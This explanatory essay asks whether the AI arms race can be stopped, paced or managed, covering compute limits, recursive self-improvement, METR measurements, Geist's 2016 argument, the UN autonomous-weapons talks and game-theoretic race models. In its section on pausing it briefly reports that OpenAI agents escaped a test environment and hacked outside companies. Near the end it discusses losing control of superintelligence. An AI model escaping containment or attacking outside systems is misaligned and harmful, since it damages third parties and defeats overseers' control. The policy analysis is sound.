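# Can the AI arms race be stopped, slowed or managed?

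## What is the AI race, and what would it mean to stop, slow or manage it?

The AI race is the competition among companies and among states to build more capable artificial intelligence, in which each competitor speeds up because it fears that the others will get ahead. It centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems that exist or are being developed at a given time. In 2026 four American companies led the field: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with them. Many of the people who run these companies say the competition is dangerous. The proposed responses are to stop developing more capable systems, to develop them more slowly, or to accept the competition and try to limit the harm. How feasible these are depends on which competition is meant, because the phrase "AI arms race" covers at least three.

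### Companies, states and armies

Companies compete for customers and investors. A better model brings in subscribers and business contracts, and that revenue pays for the chips used to build the next one. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. He writes that neither company wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. AI stocks fell in the week after the heads of both companies called for a slowdown, so restraint can cost investors money even before a competitor reacts.

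The United States and China are competing to build the strongest AI models and gain the economic and military advantages that may follow. The US government has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in 2026 it also began to restrict models. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Some company heads share the government's worry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that authoritarian states could overtake American developers, as the software developer Simon Willison recounts.

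Armed forces are adopting AI for intelligence analysis, targeting, drones and cyber operations. The term "arms race" is literally accurate only for this military competition, and much of the work does not need the newest model. Competition between AI companies still affects it. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had turned down, and one company's refusal does little if the military can buy from a competitor.

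A remedy for one of these competitions may do nothing for another. A ban on autonomous weapons would not affect competition over chatbots and coding agents. If frontier training stopped, armies could still put existing models into drones. American companies could agree to a truce among themselves without changing the competition between the United States and China.

### What goes into a frontier model

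A frontier model is a mathematical function with hundreds of billions or more adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, computers run trillions of text fragments (tokens) through the function and adjust the parameters so that it predicts the next fragment better. Developers then give the model problems to solve and reinforce whatever led to a correct answer. This second stage, called reinforcement learning, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics.

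The inputs are data, research and compute. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, needed to train and run AI. As a rule of thumb, the first stage of training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens of text, would need 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Research produces better methods, which achieve more with the same number of operations. Doubling that efficiency has the same effect as doubling the chips, so analysts often combine the two as "effective compute", *A* × *C*, where *C* is the actual number of operations and *A* is a multiplier for the quality of the methods.

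Compute is the easiest of these inputs to count and restrict. Anyone can copy data, and researchers take their ideas with them when they change employers. But chips are physical objects, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them or more, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Few firms can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. Governments can therefore block chip exports or require owners to register their chips. Legislators can also set thresholds for the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

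A limit on compute holds *C* down but lets *A* rise, so a training run of the same permitted size produces a stronger model every year. How quickly the limit weakens depends on the speed of research, and AI now does part of that research.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI, which then builds still better AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three steps. A more capable model supplies more research labour, the extra labour raises the total research effort (which also includes experiments run on chips), and the extra effort produces an even more capable model. The key question is whether the loop is strong enough to speed up over time even if the stock of chips stays the same.

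A standard economic model of how ideas accumulate makes the condition exact. Let *R* be total research effort. Then

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *R*^λ

where λ measures how much extra effort helps and β how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire and buy chips. Suppose instead that AI does all of it and *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, every advance makes the next one come sooner; if it is smaller, progress tails off. Scarce chips weaken the loop, because a million automated researchers who have to queue for experiments add much less to *R* than their number suggests.

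Nobody knows the real values, but there is some evidence on the early links. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied Anthropic from the inside in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible readings. The doubling leads Davidson to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but he is more cautious about what happens afterwards,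 since a shortage of compute could still limit progress.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of September 6, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, its staff still choose the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, is imperfect, and the fear is that once people no longer make these decisions in any meaningful way, a flaw in one generation of systems could pass into the next before anyone notices.

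### Two measurements of speed

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) on the same tasks and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this figure measures how hard a task is, though it is often misread as how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than a person would.

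In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase every year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

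OpenAI's measure is closer to ordinary work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed unaided 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users among the researchers ran up bills of $23,000 a day.

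The two measurements are hard to reconcile, since one has models completing 27-hour tasks half the time and the other has OpenAI's agents failing at more than half of tasks a tenth as long. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the figures at a stricter standard, 80% success, and found that horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as the one implied by OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. He attributes the gap to benchmarks being made up of tidy tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that agents do worse on messy ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify.

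Naam's objection is a good reason not to read "27 hours" as a description of what AI can do in an office, but it is less reassuring for anyone planning a slowdown. OpenAI's own share doubled in seven months, and international agreements take years. If METR's trend held through two years of negotiation, AI systems at the signing would have time horizons about a hundred times as long as those at the start.

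### Stopping, pacing and managing

Suppose a company trained its current best model with 10²⁶ operations and has a data centre ready for a run ten times as large, due to begin on Monday.

A pause, or halt, forbids the development of more capable frontier AI, either for a fixed time or until set conditions are met. A company could not start a training run to build a more capable model, but it could keep selling its existing model, fix its faults and study how it works. A carefully drafted rule would cover any method of increasing capability, so the company also could not put the existing model through months of further reinforcement learning to make it more capable. The rule would have to bind every frontier developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)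 reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training. That pause did not require OpenAI's competitors to stop theirs.

Pacing lets the company continue, but more slowly than it could. A rule might allow training compute to grow no more than threefold a year. The company would then shrink Monday's run to less than a third of its planned size, or wait about two years for the full version. Another kind of rule would allow the full run but impose a waiting period before the company could use the new model to improve later ones. That would directly target recursive self-improvement. Martin describes the hope behind pacing as adding just enough drag for safeguards to catch up.

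Managing the race means accepting that the competition will continue and working to limit accidents, escalation and misuse. A company could start its training run on schedule and at full size, but it might have to protect the model from thieves, test it for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and refuse certain customers. Governments might set up hotlines or agree to keep AI away from the launch of nuclear weapons. These rules forbid particular uses and careless conduct, but they don't limit how fast companies develop AI.

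In practice the categories overlap, since a safety test that takes four months slows a company down even if that isn't its purpose. One difference is what happens after the company passes every test. Under management it may start the next training run immediately, while under pacing it must still wait. Under a pause, passing matters only if the test was one of the conditions for lifting the ban.

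### The main calls for restraint

- July 2015: AI and robotics researchers sign an open letter asking for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.
- March 2023: Signatories of a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, ask AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.
- October 2025: The same institute publishes a statement for a conditional ban on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all mental work; the AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories.
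- July 2026: Employees of the leading AI companies, 1,134 at first by the count in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, ask the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development.
- September 2026: Amodei calls for pacing the frontier, and within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agree.

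## Why did Edward Geist argue in 2016 that it was too late to stop the race?

Edward Geist, a historian who studies nuclear strategy, was answering the campaign behind the July 2015 letter on autonomous weapons. The dispute was about military AI, years before any company had a model like today's. Its central question, whether a competition can still be stopped once it has started, also applies to frontier AI.

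### The 2015 letter

The computer scientist Stuart Russell had the idea for the letter, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signed it, along with AI researchers from Google, Facebook and many universities. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention. This includes an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who fit a description, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, because a person chooses their targets.

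The signatories mainly argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, do not need expensive, hard-to-get materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. They predicted that the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and sooner or later reach the black market, where terrorists, dictators and warlords could buy them. They acknowledged the argument that replacing soldiers with machines reduces casualties for the side that owns the machines, but worried that this also makes it easier to go to war. They wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The precedents they cited were the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons, and the physicists who had backed treaties against nuclear weapons in space and blinding lasers.

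The signatories presented the choice as whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one, and they thought a race was virtually inevitable once any major military power pushed ahead. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist on their side, said in an interview published by the Future of Life Institute (2017) that a race should be avoided, but that whether it can be "may be a much harder question".

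### Geist's answer

In his *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article "It's already too late to stop the AI arms race", Geist (2016) replied that the race was already well under way. His reason was that AI research and defence have long been connected.

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a report for the US research institute RAND, describes some of the history of military AI. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, argued that teaching a computer to play chess would lead to machines that could make strategic decisions in simplified military operations. The US Air Force supported the researchers who wrote the first working AI programs in the mid-1950s. In the late 1980s an American project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use AI against the Soviet Union's mobile nuclear missiles. Its software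 was meant to turn reconnaissance data into plans for nuclear strikes by crewed B-2 bombers.

The letter's signatories reasoned that a race becomes virtually inevitable once a major power pushes ahead with AI weapons. Major powers had been pushing ahead for decades, so that reasoning leads to Geist's conclusion. The signatories could answer that Geist's history covers military AI in general, while they wanted to ban only machines that choose their own targets, which barely existed in 2016. The political scientist Frank Sauer (2016), who made the case for a ban that October in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, counted only precursors and technology demonstrators. Defensive guns such as the US Navy's Phalanx could already fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person, but they repeat preprogrammed actions within tight limits and shoot at objects rather than people. The race to build machines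 that choose their own targets had therefore arguably not begun by 2016, although the wider race in military AI had.

Some analysts doubt that even the broad race should be called an arms race. Paul Scharre, who writes on military technology, opened *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) with the sentence "There is no AI arms race." In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he noted that AI takes up roughly 1% of the US defence budget and described the United States and China as being in an "adoption competition". His objection is fair if an arms race means rivals pouring money into weapons, but it has less force if a race means that each side hurries because it fears the other, since budgets don't measure fear. Scharre also warned in 2021 that the perception of a race could lead militaries to cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems.

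Geist's second premise was that some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not select or engage targets. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover them, even if states fully complied. The 1980s bomber project is an example, because its software would only have given human crews directions.

He therefore wanted AI researchers to cultivate a "security culture", a term used in nuclear facilities for staff habits of taking theft and misuse seriously. He also wanted them to monitor developments in AI weapons and prepare for "Track II" diplomacy, in which academics and former officials from rival countries talk informally. These steps were intended to lay a foundation for future arms-control agreements. Although Geist thought a ban could no longer prevent a race, he still expected states to negotiate limits on it.

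### From killer robots to missile launchers

In 2017 RAND held three workshops with nuclear experts and AI researchers, and the 2018 report draws on them to describe how AI could be used dangerously without a "killer robot". Its main example is the hunt for mobile missile launchers. Russia and China rely heavily on these trucks because an enemy who can't find a launcher can't destroy it in a first strike. A country that trusts its launchers to survive can safely wait in a crisis.

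To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker must find it, recognise it and hit it before it moves away. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be up to 10 kilometres away after ten minutes, which leaves an area of about 314 square kilometres where it might be. After three minutes, the area is about 28 square kilometres. AI can help find and recognise the launcher but does not make the warhead arrive sooner. In RAND's model, with a flight time of ten minutes, an attacker needs three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton warheads to cover a single launcher. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by could be enough. If the flight took only a few minutes, even conventional weapons might be enough.

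Because the threat depends on having weapons close to the launchers, Geist and Lohn concluded that states could agree to keep such weapons a certain distance away and check this without inspecting anyone's software. They were less hopeful about how states would perceive tracking systems. A system only has to seem effective to frighten the other side into building more missiles or firing first, and one that nearly works could be more dangerous than one that works.

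Geist later became more sceptical that AI could find everything. Lin (2025), reviewing Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, highlights two reasons. First, battlefield data may be wrong or planted by the enemy, and a commander needs a theory from outside the data to decide which data to ignore. Second, each additional sensor adds data that the computer must reconcile with the rest, and the computation needed grows faster than the computing power available. Lin notes that this second result holds for the worst case. Real battlefields may be easier, and an approximate answer may be enough. But he agrees with Geist that a threatened country would respond. It knows its own forces better than the attacker does, and it could use AI to design decoys and other countermeasures.

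If Geist is right, winning this part of the race would bring a smaller advantage than military planners hope or fear. That weakens the rational case for racing, but it might not reassure a government that believes its opponent is about to succeed.

### Does "already begun" mean "unstoppable"?

The fact that a race has started doesn't mean nobody can stop it. The United States and the Soviet Union first capped their missile numbers in 1972, more than two decades into their nuclear competition. Chemical weapons, one of the letter's own precedents, killed tens of thousands in the First World War before states agreed to ban their use. To get from "under way" to "too late to stop", Geist would need another premise, such as that states never give up a useful weapon, or that nobody could check whether they had given it up.

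The second of these is the more serious for autonomous weapons. Sauer concedes that the difference between a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may be just a software switch, and asks how an inspector could tell which way it was set at a given moment. He also concedes that the technology is useful to armies in a way that blinding lasers were not, and that much of it comes from civilian companies. His answer is that arms control will have to regulate what people do with a weapon, whereas older treaties counted hardware. He favours acting before anyone has the weapons, because everyone benefits from a verifiable ban while nobody possesses them. But he writes that even if technology overtakes the talks, "arms control remains as possible as it is sensible."

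Russell's reply, which he has argued in the 2017 short film *Slaughterbots* and in later writing, is that autonomous weapons are especially dangerous because they scale. A million soldiers with rifles need food, transport and officers, whereas a few people could launch a million small drones that need no operators. If that is the danger, the start of mass production matters much more than the first autonomous weapon. A ban that came after some armies had fielded a few could still prevent most of the harm, even if it never eliminated them all.

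Both replies seem right about autonomous weapons, but they don't refute Geist's second premise. A treaty against drone swarms would still permit the use of AI to find missile launchers.

### Other ways of being too late

People who say it is too late to stop AI often mean something other than what Geist meant.

One worry is that the technology has already spread. GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late?* warns that low barriers to entry, open-source development and near-zero costs of copying could lead to uncontrolled proliferation. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, no government can recall the copies. This is a good argument against trying to take back what existing models can do, but it has little bearing on models that nobody has trained yet.

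Another argument is that too much money is at stake. Companies have built data centres because they expect stronger models, and investors have priced the companies' shares on the same expectation. Stopping would be expensive, and those who would lose money would fight it. This makes a halt politically difficult, though not impossible, and the difficulty grows with every data centre. Hardly any of this money had been committed when Geist wrote.

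Another worry is that AI may advance a long way while states are still negotiating. Geist's point about the 1950s does not apply to this worry, which on current evidence is the most serious of the three.

Geist's pessimism also may not carry over to frontier AI, because states might be able to control the hardware it needs. At one of the 2017 workshops, participants discussed whether states could control AI by controlling data, skilled people or processing power. Several AI researchers suggested that hardware might become the limiting factor, and that the small number of factories making graphics processors might allow some control. Many others were sceptical. At a later workshop, most participants doubted that arms control for AI was feasible or desirable, and some thought it would take measures as extreme as interning AI researchers. The hardware argument looks stronger now that frontier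 training depends on chips from so few suppliers. The 2015 signatories feared autonomous weapons because these could be built without anything scarce, which is also why cheap drones are so hard to ban. Frontier models, where a halt would matter most, don't present that obstacle because they need scarce chips.

### Ten years of talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2016, by Sauer's count, 14 countries wanted a preventive ban, and no government was openly arguing for developing autonomous weapons. Formal talks began the following year. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles.

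At the review conference of November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia said the existing laws of war covered autonomous weapons.

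In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the proposal shrank over the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account is specific. Russia held up the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening delegates had put the operative parts of the text in square brackets to show they had not agreed on them. During Friday night the "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were removed by half past three.

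The 128 member states adopted a mandate for an expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, and will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, explained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," as quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

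In 2016 Sauer listed four possible results of the talks: a ban, restrictions short of a ban, a non-binding code of conduct, or nothing tangible. After ten years the first three remain formally possible, but the fourth is closest to what states have achieved. Geist's forecast has held up better than the campaigners' hopes, though perhaps not for the reason he gave. Most states favoured negotiations, but the consensus rule let a minority of major military powers block them.

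Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions, and Løvold thinks they now have to. Such a treaty might stigmatize the weapons, and Sauer has some faith in that effect. But it would probably not bind the United States or Russia, and a race continues if the leading competitors stay out.

### What armies have done in the meantime

Autonomous weapons have reached the battlefield, though less dramatically than the 2015 letter suggested. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish whether the drones had killed anyone on their own. In Ukraine, some drones have software that keeps them on target after jamming cuts the operator's signal, though a person has usually picked the target. By November 2026, activists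 cited by ABC News said that drones able to strike independently had been used in select instances but not widely deployed.

Jamming is a strong incentive to make drones more autonomous, because a drone that needs no signal can keep operating when signals are jammed. The other incentive is competition with opponents. In March 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines. As Sauer reports, Work added that the country might face a competitor more willing to do so, and would then have to decide how best to compete.

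A case from the war in Gaza is closer to Geist's second premise. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools for analysts. If the report is accurate, the software recommended targets and people approved them, so Lavender falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

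The British group Article 36, a ban advocate that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, wanted to rule out this kind of rubber-stamping, in which a person presses a button because a machine has produced a name. A treaty based on that standard would cover more than one based on a type of weapon. It would also be harder to verify, because an inspector would need to know what an officer had seen and how long the officer had thought about a decision. It would still not cover intelligence systems that track missile launchers in peacetime.

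Geist's advice to researchers has had mixed results. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let its contract expire. Other companies, including Palantir, took over the work.

Informal diplomacy may have done somewhat better. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on military AI since 2019. In November 2024, while the race was still going on, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. There is no public evidence that the dialogue led to the statement, but Geist hoped for this kind of sequence. The statement also addressed a danger that talks about killer robots had largely left out.

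Agreeing to this limit required little of either country, however. Geist and Lohn point out that neither American nor Soviet leaders had wanted to hand launch decisions to computers during the Cold War. Even the Soviet system Perimetr, designed to guarantee retaliation if Moscow's leaders were dead, kept a person in the loop. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi is not a treaty and contains no means of verification. It also doesn't cover AI that advises the people who decide, so a president could follow an AI system's recommendation to launch without violating it. Participants in the 2017 workshops disagreed about whether leaders would ever accept such advice. Geist and Lohn thought that officers who had watched AI win military exercises would come to trust it as much as human advisers, perhaps without good reason.

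## Does competition force everyone to race?

The most common argument for racing is that restraint achieves little unless the other side joins in. Robert Work's worry about a more willing competitor reflects this argument. AI companies make it about one another, and American politicians make it about China. Because the argument is about incentives, game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can help test it.

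### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

People who argue that competition forces everyone to race usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), traces this game to two mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised it in 1950. Police question two suspects separately, and each can betray the other or stay silent. Betrayal is the dominant strategy, meaning that each suspect does better by betraying whatever the other does, but both would do better if both stayed silent than if both betrayed. A promise to stay silent changes nothing, because each suspect gains by breaking it.

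In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who expects the other to wait for the stag should wait too, since half a stag is better than a rabbit, but one who expects the other to leave should go for a rabbit. The game has two equilibria, or outcomes in which neither player gains by changing course alone, and both hunters prefer the one in which they catch the stag. To reach it, they need enough confidence in each other, but no penalty for desertion. Writers on AI also call this game a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

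*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. It models a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure, and every country races. The formula leaves out a catastrophe that hits both countries because the paper treats defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and loss of control over AI as a future one. If governments do weigh that catastrophe, the race may no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

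### A worked example

Suppose winning the race is worth 1 to a side, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −9 to each side. If both hold back, each gets 0.5. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if only one side races and *q* the chance if both do. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

A side that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, so on average it gets (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−9), or 1 − 10*p*. The side that holds back gets −9*p*. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and gets 0.5 × (1 − *q*) − 9*q*, or 0.5 − 9.5*q*. The table gives one side's average result for three levels of danger.

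| Danger | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = *q* = 2% | 0.5 | 0.80 | −0.18 | 0.31 |
| *p* = *q* = 10% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.45 |
| *p* = 10%, *q* = 20% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.90 | −1.40 |

At 2%, each side does better by racing, whether the other holds back (0.80 against 0.5) or races (0.31 against −0.18). The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides race and get 0.31 each, although each would get 0.5 if both held back.

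If the danger from racing is 10%, a side whose rival holds back should also hold back, because racing alone is worth zero on average. A side whose rival races should race too, since racing is worth −0.45 on average and holding back is worth −0.90. This is a stag hunt, so the result depends on whether each side trusts the other to hold back. If a second racer raises the danger from 10% to 20%, holding back is best whatever the rival does, so neither side needs to trust the other.

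The temptation to break a mutual restraint disappears when *p* exceeds 5%, because 1 − 10*p* is then less than 0.5. This threshold is sensitive to the other numbers. A LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses a similar model but gives mutual restraint a value of 0, which raises the threshold to 10%. If catastrophe scored −99 in the example above, the threshold would be 0.5%.

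We can also calculate how much trust a side needs before restraint is the better choice. Let *r* be the chance that the other side holds back. At *p* = *q* = 10%, restraint is worth 0.5*r* − 0.9(1 − *r*) and racing is worth −0.45(1 − *r*), so restraint is better once *r* exceeds about 47%. The more dangerous both sides think the race is, the less sure each must be that the other will hold back. The threshold is 82% when the danger is 6%, and 21% when it is 20%.

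### Safety, enmity and information

The example gives each side only two choices, but a developer can also race with more care or less. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) analyses this choice in the best-known formal model of an AI race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is large, capability affects who wins more than cutting safety does.

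A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the expected loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. Safety therefore falls with more teams (*n*) or more enmity (*e*), and rises when skill matters more (*µ*).

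Information makes things worse. If every team knows every capability, the leader can see how far ahead it is. It needs only enough speed to make it pointless for the runner-up to cut more corners, and in equilibrium it sets its safety at its lead divided by *e*. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones gamble. For *µ* = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

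| Teams and enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, it is always safest for teams to know no one's capability, including their own, but the other results have exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

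The result about information seems to count against the openness that most proposals for a slowdown require. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion because its firms can react to each other. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from zero to a top speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, measured as a fraction of that top speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster that ends both firms' profits may strike at any time. If a firm learns only after a delay what its rival has built internally, the rival can gain a large lead before the firm responds, which makes breaking a mutual slowdown more attractive.

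The two models reach different conclusions because teams decide only once in the older model and repeatedly in the newer one. In a single decision, a team that knows a rival is close only has more reason to hurry. Over a series of decisions, a firm that can see its rival speed up can respond, and the prospect of that response discourages cheating. AI developers make such decisions for years, so the newer model fits them better for most of a race, though the older one may fairly describe a final sprint. Abraham and colleagues likewise find, in a version of their game with many rounds, that cooperation is easier while the final breakthrough is unlikely to come in any given round.

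Fudenberg and Koh also calculate when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster, is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), permanent joint pacing cannot last, because either firm gains by racing. Above (1 − *g*)α, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between these limits, racing and pacing are both possible. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. In one example with a danger of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing, then speeds up once the rival catches up, earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. This small loss is enough to deter a leader from slowing down by itself.

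Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because firms that keep to its speed give up less growth. But pacing can fail if it starts too late. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader does better to keep racing, because waiting for safety research to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while the danger continued.

### The Manhattan Trap

*Racing to the Precipice* never treats a disaster as worse than losing to a hated rival, but the dispute over superintelligence is largely about whether it would be. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) criticise calls for a US project to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Those calls rest on the assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. Katzke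 and Futerman grant these assumptions but argue that, if they hold, the race is extremely dangerous.

A decisive advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. A nuclear-armed rival that saw this coming would have a strong reason to attack the AI project before it was finished. The United States could try to hide the project, but the data centres and their electricity use would be hard to conceal. Theft of the results would erase the American lead, but preventing theft would give rivals more reason to attack.

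The next danger is loss of control. To overpower every other army and every other AI system, a superintelligence would probably have to improve very quickly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. A machine that could defeat any army would also threaten the state that built it. Even if the machine could be controlled, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and could stage a coup.

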